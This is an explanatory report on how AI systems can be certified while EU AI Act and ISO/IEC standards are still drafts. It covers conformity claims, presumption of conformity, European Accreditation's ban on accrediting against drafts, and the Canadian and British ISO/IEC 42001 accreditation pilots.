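# Certifying AI systems against safety standards that are still being drafted

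## What a conformity claim says, and which AI standards are finished

Conformity assessment means showing that a product, process, organisation or person meets specified requirements. Its best-known form is certification, in which an independent body audits or tests something and then states in writing that it meets the requirements. The requirements usually come from a standard, a technical document that experts draft in committee and a standards organisation publishes. Manufacturers use conformity assessment to bring lifts, toys and medical devices to the European market, and buyers in many countries ask suppliers for quality management or information security certificates.

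Buyers and insurers now want certificates for AI systems. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, includes conformity assessment and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure. Most of the standards that such certificates would cite are not yet final. An evaluation provider, meaning a company or institute that tests AI systems for others, therefore has customers who want a certificate but often has no finished standard to certify against. The claims it can truthfully make in the meantime depend on what a claim of conformity contains and how far each standard has progressed.

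### The parts of a claim

A complete conformity claim identifies the thing assessed, the criteria and their edition, the date, the assessor and the verdict. If a company that sells software for ranking job applicants puts "certified safe AI" on its website, nobody can check the claim. A fuller claim might be that on 3 November 2026 a named certification body found that the company's quality management system met EN 18286:2026, the European standard for quality management at organisations that provide AI systems. A reader can check each part of this claim and see what it leaves out. The certification body examined how the company organises its work but did not measure whether the software ranks applicants accurately or fairly, so a buyer who needs to know that must ask for different evidence.

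The criteria must specify an edition because a standard can change while its number stays the same. CEN and CENELEC, the European Committee for Standardization and its electrotechnical counterpart, publish European Standards under the prefix EN and circulate drafts under the prefix prEN. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft numbered prEN 18228, follows the common rule that a dated reference means only the cited edition applies, while an undated one means the latest edition applies. It lists one essential reference, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight, with the year left as "20XX". An assessor who worked to the May 2026 text of prEN 18228 would therefore depend on a second draft with no fixed edition. That second draft has also been reorganised. Portail Qualité, the Luxembourg government's website on quality and standards, lists logging, transparency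 and human oversight as three separate parts of prEN 18229.

A date ties the claim to one edition of the standard, one version of the product and one state of the law. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026, amends the AI Act. Among many other changes, it reworded Article 17(2), on fitting quality management to the size of the company, to single out small and mid-sized firms. The change is modest, but claims of conformity with Article 17 made in June and August 2026 refer to different texts.

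A conformity verdict is only as informative as its acceptance criteria, the results that count as a pass. prEN 18228 requires a provider to set objective criteria for deciding which risks are acceptable, but the draft doesn't fix an acceptable level. Two companies could therefore both conform while tolerating quite different amounts of risk. A buyer who knew only that a company "conforms to prEN 18228" would know that it had set a threshold and worked to it, but would need the company's own criteria to learn what that threshold was.

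### Who stands behind the assessor

Certification usually involves three kinds of organisation. A standards organisation publishes the criteria. A certification body audits or tests against them and issues the certificate. An accreditation body assesses the certification body and formally finds it competent for a stated task. The accreditation body does not inspect the certified company's product, except perhaps incidentally while observing an auditor.

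The words "for a stated task" limit what accreditation can support. Accreditation to audit information security does not show that a body can audit AI, and the accreditation mark lends no support to an AI certificate outside that scope. EU law applies a similar idea to notified bodies, which member states designate to carry out assessments required by EU legislation. The European Parliament and Council added a list of codes to the AI Act that classifies AI systems by the product law that covers them or their biometric use, and also by their underlying technology. The list has separate codes for machine learning on images and video, for generative AI, and for emerging technologies including AI agents. A notified body may assess only the types of system for which it is designated, so when a claim names a notified body, it is useful to ask which codes that body holds.

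A company can also assess itself, and the AI Act allows this for most high-risk AI systems. The company then signs a declaration of conformity, stating on its own responsibility that its product meets named requirements. The claim has the same five parts, with the provider as the assessor.

### From working draft to the Official Journal

International standards on AI come from a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). A project begins with a proposal for new work. Experts write a working draft, then a committee draft for the members of their committee to criticise. The national members then vote and comment on a Draft International Standard (DIS), whose technical content can still change. If a Final Draft (FDIS) follows, the members can only accept or reject it, and the standard is published after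 they approve it. The members later review published editions and confirm, revise or withdraw them.

When a standard is meant to support a law, the European route adds a request from the European Commission at the start and a check by the Commission at the end. EN 18286 is the first AI Act standard to have completed all the steps.

| Step | What happens | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Standardisation request | The Commission asks for standards to support a law | May 2023 |
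| New work item | The standards bodies approve a project for one standard | October 2024 |
| Public enquiry | National members circulate the prEN, comment and vote | 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 |
| Formal vote | Members accept or reject the revised text | Closed 11 June 2026 |
| Adoption | The text becomes a European Standard | 12 July 2026 |
| Citation | The Commission publishes the reference in the EU's Official Journal | In effect 14 October 2026 |

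The newsletter writer adamleonsmith gives the dates up to the end of the enquiry in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The date of the vote comes from iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence*, and the last two dates come from Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The standard took about three years and five months from request to citation, including seventeen months before its own project was approved.

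At the enquiry stage, as adamleonsmith explains, each country has twelve weeks to vote and comment. Seventeen partner and liaison organisations, including the European Trade Union Confederation and the consumer body ANEC, can also comment. The circulated draft looks much like a standard, with numbered clauses, requirements and annexes, and national bodies may issue it under their own numbers. The Slovenian standards institute, for instance, distributes prEN 18228 as oSIST prEN 18228:2026. The cover carries a warning that the document may change without notice and "shall not be referred to as a European Standard". After adoption, the national members must take over the finished text unaltered, so EN 18286 appears in Britain as BS EN 18286.

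International and European standards bodies can also develop a standard jointly. Agreements between them allow a European Standard to adopt an international one in full, and a joint draft then carries several prefixes. In late 2025, for example, one AI draft was labelled prEN ISO/IEC DIS 24970. A certificate that cites the number without the prefixes does not show what stage the text had reached.

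Commission officials attend meetings of the European AI committee, JTC 21, as observers and do not draft. The Commission formally assesses a standard after it is published. It told an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it reviews the finished standard and, if the result is positive, adopts a decision to publish the standard's reference in the Official Journal. A European Standard written at the Commission's request is called a harmonised standard, but it gains its special legal effect only when its reference is published there.

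### Presumption of conformity

A provider that meets a cited harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. This is called the presumption of conformity. In its public answers on AI standards, the European Commission describes it as a shift in the burden of proof, because public authorities that doubt the provider's compliance have to disprove it. Without a cited standard, a provider can still comply, but it has to show that it meets each requirement itself, which costs more and has a less certain outcome.

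The presumption of conformity applies only to the legal requirements that the standard covers. Each cited standard has an annex that maps its clauses to articles of the law. For example, a provider whose quality management system fully meets EN 18286 gains no presumption about the accuracy or cybersecurity of its product.

Even a claim about quality management needs careful wording. In its revised standardisation request, the European Commission described the presumption of conformity as covering Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, which set the requirements for the system itself. Quality management is in Article 17, and adamleonsmith, writing before the standard was final, said only that the standard would "hopefully" confer the presumption there. The 2026 amendment suggests that the presumption can extend to Article 17, since it refers to a presumption for both the requirements on systems and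 the obligations on providers, which include that article. An assessor who relies on EN 18286 would do well to cite Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which lists the standard, and to claim no more than the decision's terms allow.

### Four meanings of "unfinished"

People may call an AI standard unfinished when it is still a draft, when it is published but the regulator has not recognized it, when it is published but being revised for a new edition, or when nobody has started writing it. The difference matters in practice because an assessor can at least test against a draft, but has nothing to cite if no text exists.

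Most of the AI Act standards are still drafts. The Commission asked for standards in ten areas: risk management, the quality and governance of datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. Only quality management had a published harmonised standard by late October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that is kept up to date. Besides risk management and the three parts of prEN 18229, Portail Qualité lists drafts on cybersecurity (prEN 18282) and on methods for evaluating computer vision (prEN 18281). This is awkward for an evaluation provider, because the finished standard covers the company's organisation, while the subjects nearest to testing, such as accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, are still open.

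In the summer of 2026, EN 18286 was published but not yet recognised. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) announced the approval and said the Commission would probably publish the reference later in the year. Between 12 July and 14 October, a company could follow every clause of the standard and truthfully say so, but it had no presumption of conformity. The standard's legal weight changed in October although its text did not, so a certificate from September 2026 that promised the presumption would have been false when issued. Other published texts may never be recognised. EN 18274:2026, on the competence of professional AI ethicists, is a full European Standard, but the Parliament's researchers count only EN 18286 as a harmonised standard for the Act.

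The third situation, a published standard under revision, has mostly yet to arise under the AI Act. The only candidate, EN 18286, is a few months old. Others could reach this stage quickly, however. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary fast-track procedure that lets an AI standard skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry. The committee then leaves the enquiry comments for the next version, which it starts work on straight after publication. A standard published this way would be valid and open to citation while the committee worked on its replacement.

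Work has not started on a harmonised standard for general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT and Gemini. European Parliament Research found that as of October 2026 the Commission had not issued a request for one. The Commission points instead to its Code of Practice, a voluntary document that it considers comparable to a standard as a practical tool. The Code's legal effect is different, however, because the European Parliament and Council state in the amending regulation that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A laboratory that tests a language model for dangerous capabilities can report how its work relates to the Code, but there is no European standard or draft for it to cite.

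The amended AI Act also obliges the Commission to request further standards for high-risk products whose makers must satisfy both the Act and an older product law, such as medical devices that contain AI. Those standards are still to come. They are to build on the harmonised AI standards cited in the Official Journal, but only one has been cited so far.

### Missed deadlines and new dates

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to finish the standards for high-risk AI systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline, and the Commission extended it to August 2025, which they also missed. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, which would have left companies to meet legal requirements without the standards meant to explain how.

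The legislators responded by postponing the rules. Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, as in hiring or law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that is, or forms part of, a product covered by existing EU safety law. The stated reason is that standards, "common specifications" (technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself where standards are lacking) and other guidance were late, as were the national authorities that were to supervise the system. The European Parliament and Council judged that these delays put the effective start of the rules at risk and threatened to raise the cost of compliance so much that the original date was no longer justified.

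The obligations will start on both new dates even if the draft standards slip again, although the regulation's preamble calls on the Commission to have supporting measures in place in due time. As a rough guide to what is possible, EN 18286 took eleven and a half months from the opening of its enquiry to its citation. The enquiry text of prEN 18228, the risk management standard, dates from May 2026 and its Slovenian edition from 1 July. At the same pace, the Commission might cite it between April and June 2027, about half a year before the first deadline. This forecast is weak because it rests on one precedent. The fast track could shorten the wait, and disputes over how to weigh risks to fundamental rights could lengthen it.

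The high-risk rules generally do not apply to a system already on the market before its compliance date until its design changes significantly. Providers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Demand for certificates will therefore be spread over time, and some of it will come from buyers whose suppliers have no legal duty to comply yet.

Secondary accounts disagree on several of these dates, so a claim that depends on one should use the date in the Official Journal. A European Parliament Research briefing dates the adoption of the amending regulation to 29 May 2026, but the official text is dated 8 July, was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. The same briefing places the publication of EN 18286 in October, the month of its citation. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), from the Spanish engineering site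 Ingenieros.es, gives 19 October, but that was the day the Commission announced the citation. Companies could first invoke the presumption on 14 October.

The procedure for making these standards may change before the drafts are done. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), written for the technology policy group OpenForum Europe, reports that the Commission proposed a new law on European standardisation in October 2026. The proposed law would repeal Regulation 1025/2012, under which the Commission issues its requests.

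### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

While the European standards were being prepared, companies could already seek certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, controls and internal audits an organisation uses to govern its development or use of AI. The certificate covers the organisation's management system, within a stated scope. An auditor may look at particular AI systems as samples of how the organisation works, but certification does not establish that a given model is accurate, secure or safe.

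The certificate also gives no presumption of conformity under the AI Act, because the Commission has not cited ISO/IEC 42001 in the Official Journal as a harmonised standard for the Act. According to the Commission, the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system that the Act requires, so it asked for a new standard. In an ISO-type management system, an organisation pursues objectives that it has largely set for itself. In the European standard, as adamleonsmith explains, "quality" means compliance with the provider's obligations under the Act, which surprises readers who know the word from ordinary quality management.

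The two also differ in how much choice they leave to the company. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation selects the controls that suit its risks from a list. A harmonised standard for the AI Act cannot give the provider that choice, adamleonsmith notes, because the legal obligations are not optional. The risk management draft also has a different focus. It covers harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and its scope expressly excludes risks to the organisation itself.

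The letters EN in a standard's name show that the European standards bodies adopted the text, but not that the Commission cited it for the AI Act. ISO/IEC 42001 also has a European edition, which *What is this standard BS EN 18286:2026*, a guide from the British standards body BSI, calls BS EN ISO/IEC 42001. A company that already holds the ISO certificate still has a head start, because EN 18286 includes a mapping between the Act's obligations and an existing ISO/IEC 42001 system. The company can use the mapping to find which of its procedures and records carry over and what work remains under Article 17.

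## The view that only a published standard can be certified

The cover of every Draft International Standard carries a notice about its status. According to the notice on ISO/SAE (2020), a draft on cybersecurity in road vehicles, the committee could still alter the text, which "may not be referred to as an International Standard until published". Read literally, these words restrict only what people call the document. An engineer could test a car against the draft and report the result, as long as they called the text a draft.

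Europe's accreditation bodies are stricter. With one exception, they refuse to accredit anyone for work against a draft. A buyer relies on a certificate partly because an official process has settled the requirements behind it. Until then, the requirements are proposals, and a certificate would give them an authority that the national members might still withhold. The same cover states that national regulations may one day refer to the text. Members weigh this when they vote, so an assessor who certifies against the draft acts before the people responsible have decided.

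### How European accreditation bodies reached their rule

The position was less settled in 2015, when ISO was about to publish a new edition of ISO 9001, its quality management standard. Certification bodies wanted to offer certificates as soon as it appeared. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF), then the worldwide association of accreditation bodies, gave them non-binding advice in its *Transition Planning Guidance for ISO 9001:2015* (2015). Under this guidance, audit work against the Draft International Standard could not count towards a certificate, and auditors had to reassess all of it later. Work against the Final Draft could count once the person deciding on the certificate had reviewed whether it was still valid.

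In *ISO 9001* (2015), a bulletin, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) offered to start assessing certification bodies against the final draft in July, about two months before the standard was published. UKAS expected no major changes after that, but it would not grant accreditation until a comparison with the published text was complete.

The American accreditation body ANAB decided sooner, accrediting BSI for ISO 9001:2015 on the basis of the final draft. BSI (2015), which runs a certification business as well as publishing standards, announced the accreditation on 28 August 2015. It could begin audits against the draft at once, but it could not issue accredited certificates until ISO published the standard.

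The question came up again in March 2018, shortly before ISO published ISO 45001, on health and safety at work. European Accreditation, the association of Europe's national accreditation bodies, addressed it in *Question 35.6 Accreditation to Draft Standards* (2018). The questioner recalled that some accreditation bodies had accredited against the 2015 final draft and asked whether they could do so again. The association's certification committee replied that accreditation "can only be delivered against a formal, published, standard", and that neither kind of draft was acceptable.

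The committee cited Regulation (EC) 765/2008, which defines accreditation in EU law as a formal statement that an assessor meets the requirements of harmonised standards, and any additional requirements such as those of a sector scheme, to carry out a specific activity. The committee seems to have reasoned that a draft is not a harmonised standard and so cannot support accreditation. The definition supports the rule only in part, because the harmonised standards it mentions are those that the certification body itself must meet, whereas ISO 45001 contains requirements for the body's clients. The definition does not settle whether the clients' standard must also be final.

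European Accreditation's laboratory committee later received the same questions, along with a new one about whether the answer depends on the type of standard. The reply in European Accreditation's *49.2 Question on Accreditation of draft standards*, updated in March 2026, rests on a general rule that the association's Technical Management Board had adopted the month before. Under that rule, Resolution 2026 (25) 01, accreditation requires a standard that "has completed the formal approval process and that has been published" (European Accreditation, 2026). An accreditation scope, the official list of what an assessor is competent to do, may not refer to a draft, even one that a standards organisation has published as a draft. National accreditation bodies have little room to depart from the rule, because European Accreditation's *Register of EA resolutions* (2019) obliges them to follow the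 resolutions it contains, and the association said it would add this one.

### The levels of standards

The resolution applies to standards at "levels 3, 4 and 5". These labels come from European Accreditation's *EA Multilateral Agreement* (EA-1/06, 2022), in which the national accreditation bodies agree to recognise one another's work. The agreement sorts requirements by whom or what they govern.

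| Level | What it covers | Established example | AI management systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements for accreditation bodies | ISO/IEC 17011 | ISO/IEC 17011 |
| 2 | The type of assessment | Management system certification | Management system certification |
| 3 | General requirements for the assessor | ISO/IEC 17021-1 | ISO/IEC 17021-1 |
| 4 | Extra requirements for the assessor in one field | ISO/IEC 27006, on information security | ISO/IEC 42006 |
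| 5 | The standard or method that the assessor applies | ISO 9001 | ISO/IEC 42001 |

The agreement is older than ISO/IEC 42006 and 42001, so their places in the table follow from its rules. Level 4 is for standards that assessors can use only together with a level 3 standard. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, fits there because ISO (2025) describes it as a set of additional requirements that builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1. It was still missing from European Accreditation's *List of EA publications and international documents* (2025) in October 2025, and the association's General Assembly has to approve the use of such field-specific standards. ISO/IEC 42001 belongs at level 5 because auditors apply it to their clients, as they do ISO 9001.

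Accreditation can go ahead while a level 4 standard is unfinished. The Dutch Accreditation Council (RvA) reports in *Our customer awareness* that it granted its first two accreditations for ISO/IEC 42001 in January 2025. ISO/IEC 42006, which sets the specialist requirements for AI auditors, was still a final draft that month (ISO, 2025). The general standard for certification bodies and the standard for their clients had both been published, and the agreement calls for level 4 documents only where they exist. The two accreditations therefore seem compatible with the 2026 rule, if their scope did not cite the draft.

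A standard can also be published internationally while its European version is still a draft. ISO published ISO/IEC 42006 thirteen months before the German standards institute, DIN (2026), issued the European adoption as a draft in August 2026. An accreditation scope could presumably cite the ISO edition in the meantime, since European Accreditation's list includes several level 4 standards without the EN prefix.

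For the AI Act standards, the rule requires publication but not citation in the Official Journal. It therefore stopped blocking accreditation for EN 18286 in July 2026, three months before the Commission cited the standard. It still blocks accreditation for prEN 18228, the risk management draft, as a standard in its own right.

### A draft as the assessor's own method

The resolution's exception covers level 5 standards. An accreditation scope may mention a draft "only as a CAB's developed and validated method/procedure". A CAB, or conformity assessment body, is a certifier, laboratory or inspector. The CAB adopts the draft as its own method, takes responsibility for it and has to show that it works.

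RvA's *Policy rule Accreditations* (2025) illustrates the evidence an accreditation body expects. The assessor must show that it carries out the activity in a controlled way and that the results are correct and reliable. It must also validate its methods, starting with an analysis of the risk that they give unreliable results.

A laboratory that wanted to use the test procedures in prEN 18281, the draft on evaluating computer vision, could write them up as its own numbered procedure. It could then run the tests on systems with known faults and measure how often they found the faults and how much the results varied between runs. If the accreditation body accepted this evidence, the laboratory could issue accredited reports under its own procedure, but it could not claim that the results showed conformity with a European Standard. When the committee revised the draft, the laboratory would have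 to decide whether to change its procedure and validate it again.

The exception suits test methods better than management standards. A laboratory can check a measurement against a known answer, but no comparable check exists for a requirement that managers review risks every year. The resolution does not explain what validating such a requirement would involve. The exception is therefore more useful to an evaluation provider that measures accuracy or robustness than to one that audits how companies are run.

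### Claims that nobody assessed

At the same meeting, the Technical Management Board dealt with certificates that mention more than the assessor examined. Under Resolution 2026 (25) 02, the description of what a product, process or service certificate covers must match the requirements of the certification scheme and may not include claims that the scheme leaves out. European Accreditation gives the example of a food safety certificate that mentions a protected designation of origin, the EU label for foods tied to a particular place, when the scheme has no requirements on origin. New certificates have had to comply since 17 February 2026, and certification bodies must correct existing ones before 17 February 2029. Until then, buyers may still see older accredited certificates with unchecked claims.

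This closes a loophole in the ban on drafts. A certification body might assess an AI product under a published scheme and add the words "aligned with prEN 18228" to the certificate. An accredited product certificate may no longer carry that phrase unless the scheme contains the draft's requirements.

The resolution, however, refers to ISO/IEC 17065, which governs bodies that certify products, processes and services. Bodies that certify management systems work under ISO/IEC 17021-1, so the resolution's wording does not cover an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The same added phrase would mislead a buyer just as much on such a certificate.

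### Testing the reasons for the rule

Mutual recognition gives accreditation bodies a practical reason to want a common rule. Under the European Accreditation agreement, each member must accept the others' accreditation systems as equivalent to its own. When asked, it must also declare that certificates from assessors accredited by other members are as reliable as those from assessors it accredited itself. If one country accredited assessors to certify against draft standards and its neighbour refused to, the neighbour would have to vouch for certificates whose basis it had rejected.

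This shows why members need the same rule, but not why the rule has to be a ban. They could all agree to accept final drafts on the same conditions. The ban is easier to apply, because anyone can check whether a standard has been published, while judging how settled a draft is takes expertise and can lead to disagreement.

A second benefit is that certificates can be compared. The IAF guidance treats certificates to the same standard from different accredited bodies as equivalent, which makes sense only if the requirements are the same. Two certificates to successive drafts could rest on different requirements. Naming the exact draft on each certificate would show the difference, but buyers would then have to find and compare both texts, which is work that certificates are largely meant to spare them.

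Accreditation bodies also want a fixed text that a company and its auditor can both refer to when they disagree. This is a good reason to exclude a Draft International Standard, since a company might fail a requirement that the committee later deletes, but it is a weaker reason to exclude a final draft. When ISO's members were voting on the final draft of ISO 9001:2026, the certification body LRQA told its clients that the content was "effectively fixed". LRQA benefits commercially when clients prepare early, but its description fits ISO's procedure. The remaining risks are that members reject the text or that publication is delayed.

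Requirements can also change after a standard is published, though at a known date and usually with a transition period. In the Netherlands, RvA normally leaves the edition out of an accreditation scope, so that the accreditation follows the current version of the standard. If a new edition requires different skills, RvA may ask the assessor to apply for an extension.

Dutch practice also offers an alternative to a ban, which is to label the uncertainty. Some assessors need accreditation before a government will designate them, but cannot demonstrate their work until they are designated. RvA can give them a one-year accreditation, labelled as temporary, and then observe their first assessment. It also accredits voluntary assessments against legal requirements, provided the assessor states only justified confidence and does not declare that the law has been met. Accreditation bodies could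 treat drafts in a similar way. A defender of the ban can reply that a temporary accreditation has a fixed end, whereas nobody can promise when a draft will be finished. The AI Act standards, for example, have missed two deadlines.

The rule's main drawback is delay. Three companies approached RvA about ISO/IEC 42001 around December 2023, when ISO and the IEC published it, and the first two accreditations followed thirteen months later. If prEN 18228 moves at the pace of EN 18286, CEN and CENELEC could publish it in early 2027. If accreditation then took another thirteen months, the first accreditations would come after 2 December 2027, when the first high-risk obligations begin. ISO/IEC 42001 was a new kind of standard for accreditation bodies, so accreditation for the next one may be faster.

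The rule appears to allow early preparation, which would shorten the wait. UKAS's procedure from 2015 would still comply, because UKAS assessed certification bodies during the draft stage but granted accreditation only after publication. Certification bodies can also sell gap analyses, which list where a client falls short of a draft. The IAF encouraged these for ISO 9001 even at the Draft International Standard stage.

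### Whether the rule covers every honest claim

The 2026 resolutions govern accreditation, but much assessment takes place without it. Under the European Accreditation agreement, a report or certificate counts as accredited only if it refers to the accreditation. Even notified bodies do not always need accreditation. The group that represents conformity assessment bodies has complained that some national authorities assess notified bodies without using it (European Accreditation, 2025). The resolutions also apply only in the area the agreement covers, and an accreditation in Canada has been based on a draft standard.

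The word "standard" is also broader than it sounds. Level 5 includes "other normative documents", which organisations other than standards bodies can write. A bulletin from the Estonian standards body (EVS, 2026) describes new guidance, EN ISO/IEC 17007:2026, on writing requirements for conformity assessment. The guidance's intended users include industry consortia and scheme owners, which set the rules of certification schemes.

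An unaccredited evaluation provider can therefore state that it assessed a company against the May 2026 text of prEN 18228, and report its findings, without breaking either the European rule or the notice on the draft's cover. The accreditation bodies have a good case against accredited certificates to drafts, but their rule does not make every other claim about a draft dishonest. To justify extending the rule to those claims, they would have to show that readers mistake an accurately labelled draft certificate for an ordinary one. European Accreditation offered no evidence of this in its 2018 answer or its 2026 announcement.

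## The view that a draft can be used if the claim names it

Suppose an assessor examines a company in November 2026 and reports that it met every requirement in the May 2026 text of prEN 18228, the European draft on AI risk management. The report will still be true even if CEN and CENELEC rewrite half the clauses before they publish the standard, because it records what the assessor examined, against which text and on what date. It becomes false only if somebody shortens it to "meets the European standard on risk management".

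People who favour using drafts also argue that assessors can offer services before a committee finishes its work, and that the committee can learn from what the assessors find. But a buyer cannot infer from a claim about a dated draft that the company will meet the final standard, or that the draft's requirements are adequate.

### Two assessments in Canada

The Standards Council of Canada's *AI accreditation pilot lessons learned report* (2024) describes an attempt to apply this idea. The council (SCC) represents Canada at ISO and the IEC and is the country's accreditation body. Canadian experts had proposed the work that became ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. The SCC wanted certification services to be available as early as possible, so it prepared its accreditation programme while the international committee was still writing the standard.

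The pilot had two tracks. In one, the accounting firm Ernst & Young assessed ATB Financial, a financial institution in Alberta, against the draft of ISO/IEC 42001. In the other, the Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit that writes certification criteria, assessed one of ATB's AI systems under its own scheme. The SCC wanted to assess both the organisation and the product, as regulators do for medical devices.

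EY first translated the draft's requirements into specific control activities it could check, such as keeping an inventory of AI systems, and listed the documents that would show each one was being done. To see whether the draft made a practical difference, ATB completed the Canadian government's Algorithmic Impact Assessment before and after the work. This questionnaire scores an algorithm on its intended use, its risks and the measures that reduce them, and ATB's score for those measures went up.

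That result is encouraging but weak, because the pilot had one company and no comparison group. Between the two scores, EY also helped ATB towards compliance, which a certification body would not do in a normal audit. The SCC wanted to know whether the draft was clear enough for repeatable assessments too, but the pilot had only one assessor, so it could not show whether a second would have reached the same verdict.

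The participants had not expected to work from a draft, but publication slipped and the SCC chose to carry on without the final text. Staff from the participating organisations had to join the Canadian committee that mirrors the international one before they could read the draft, which delayed the project. The participants also worried about working hard to meet criteria that would later change. The SCC responded by showing them updates to the draft and passing their comments to the committee.

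For the other track, ATB chose a recommender system called Next Best Conversation, which suggests topics for staff to discuss with a customer. According to the RAI Institute's *Responsible AI Certification Scheme Successfully Piloted with SCC, ATB and FAIRLY AI*, the institute adapted its criteria to the system, reviewed and scored ATB's answers and documents, and gave the system a "provisional" certification. The label fairly describes the status of the criteria, but a buyer would also want to know how independent the assessor was. The institute had written the criteria it applied, and ATB was a member that had built its responsible AI practice with the institute's support.

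### What the pilot changed

The pilot directly tested the idea that early use improves a standard, and on that point it was disappointing. EY found that words such as "organization" and "bias" caused confusion about what the draft required and of whom. The Canadian committee passed this on, but the Standards Council of Canada (SCC) reports that "the feedback could not be incorporated into ISO/IEC 42001". The SCC expects a separate standard on AI terms, ISO/IEC 22989, and better training to help instead.

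The pilot had more effect on the people and documents around the standard. The RAI Institute removed or changed about five of the roughly 100 questions in its scheme. ATB made AI impact assessment a required practice. Sartoretto writes in *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness*, an SCC article, that the council also updated its requirements, guidance and assessor training. It tightened its expectations about evidence and clarified what auditors need to know.

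Some of these changes address problems that EY and ATB encountered. Their hardest task was checking whether ATB's list of AI models was complete. Teams outside the usual technical departments build models, vendors supply others, and ordinary business software may contain AI that nobody has listed. An auditor who samples from an incomplete list can miss the riskiest system, so it makes sense that the SCC included AI inventories among the needs it identified from the pilot.

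Other difficulties needed guidance from the SCC. ATB was sometimes unsure whether it had to produce all the evidence listed or only some of it. A company might also manage its older AI systems well and its generative AI poorly, and the pilot did not resolve how an auditor should weigh that in a single verdict. Sartoretto adds that ISO/IEC 42001 is deliberately general. In higher-risk settings, the SCC would pair it with sector schemes that contain testable criteria, as certifiers already do in food safety.

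### Accreditation on a draft standard for auditors

The SCC accredited MHM Advisory, its first certification body in the field, when ISO/IEC 42001 was final but ISO/IEC 42006, the companion standard for auditors, was still a draft. The SCC used the draft. Elias Rafoul, who heads accreditation at the SCC, said the pilot had given enough evidence to set expectations for auditors' competence and for observing them at work, so services could start "without waiting for the final text". After the final text appeared in July 2025, the SCC began moving MHM's accreditation to it. New applicants must meet the published edition.

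In this arrangement, MHM's clients are certified to a published standard, and the draft affected only the decision about who may audit them. If the final version sets stricter requirements for auditors, the SCC can require MHM to show the extra competence without changing what its clients must do. The remaining risk is that an auditor who satisfied the draft lacked some skill that the final version requires, in which case the early certificates deserve less trust than later ones.

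The European rule against putting drafts in an accreditation scope would now exclude this approach. It is also unclear how much time the draft saved. The Dutch accreditation body, RvA, granted its first accreditations in January 2025, also before ISO/IEC 42006 was final. MacCoon's *Piloting conformity assessment for responsible AI* reports that the SCC planned to launch its programme that March. Citing the draft does have the advantage of tying the accreditation to a written list of what AI auditors must know. Without such a text, an accreditation body has to draw up its own list.

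### The British pilot

Britain also involved certification bodies early, but asked them to comment on the draft instead of certifying against it. In December 2022, BSI and the accreditation body UKAS held a workshop during the public comment period for ISO/IEC 42001. McGarr writes in *Pioneering new certification body engagement with ISO/IEC 42001* that many participants asked what particular terms meant, much as EY did in Canada. BSI's AI committee then received their agreed comments for use in finalising the standard. A committee can evidently get practical criticism from certifiers without anyone being certified against the draft. However, a workshop will not expose problems that appear only in a real audit, such as ATB's incomplete inventory.

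The UKAS accreditation pilot came later and used the published standard. Six certification bodies applied for the first phase, and UKAS eventually listed seven in that group and 12 more in a second group. UKAS staff observed audits in the UK, the United States, China and India. In November 2025, BSI announced that it had received the first accreditation (BSI, 2025).

| | Canada | United Kingdom |
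|---|---|---|
| Text for the assessed company in the pilot | Draft ISO/IEC 42001 | Published ISO/IEC 42001:2023 |
| Certification bodies in the pilot | One for ISO/IEC 42001 (EY) | Seven, then 12 more |
| First accredited body | MHM Advisory | BSI |
| Timing | Before July 2025 | Announced 17 November 2025 |
| Status of ISO/IEC 42006 at that time | Draft | Published |

UKAS also faced the problem of the unfinished auditor standard. It warned applicants that requirements still in development, such as ISO/IEC 42006, could affect when assessments began, and meanwhile developed competence criteria for its own assessment teams. UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* now lists the 2025 edition of ISO/IEC 42006 as part of the basis for accreditation. The British pilot tested more certification bodies than the Canadian one, and no British accreditation had to move from a draft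 to a final text. However, British accreditation came at least four months later than Canadian accreditation.

Buyers kept asking for certificates in the meantime. Jose Costa of MHM Advisory told Sartoretto that clients already wanted to know where their data was and how suppliers trained their models. He also warned about cheap certificates from unaccredited bodies. Costa's firm competes with those bodies, so he has an interest in the warning, but waiting is still a problem because some buyers will take an unchecked certificate if accredited ones are unavailable.

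### Wi-Fi products certified to a draft

Makers of wireless equipment faced a similar market in 2006. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) was writing 802.11n, an amendment to its wireless networking standard that made connections faster by sending several streams of data at once. Manufacturers were already selling products based on the drafts, and buyers could not tell whether one brand would work with another. The Wi-Fi Alliance, an industry association that certifies such products, announced that it would certify them first to a draft and later to the final standard (Wi-Fi Alliance, 2006). At the time, the IEEE expected to finish in early 2008. It finished in September 2009, more than two years after the Alliance's laboratories began testing on 25 June 2007 (Wi-Fi Alliance, 2007).

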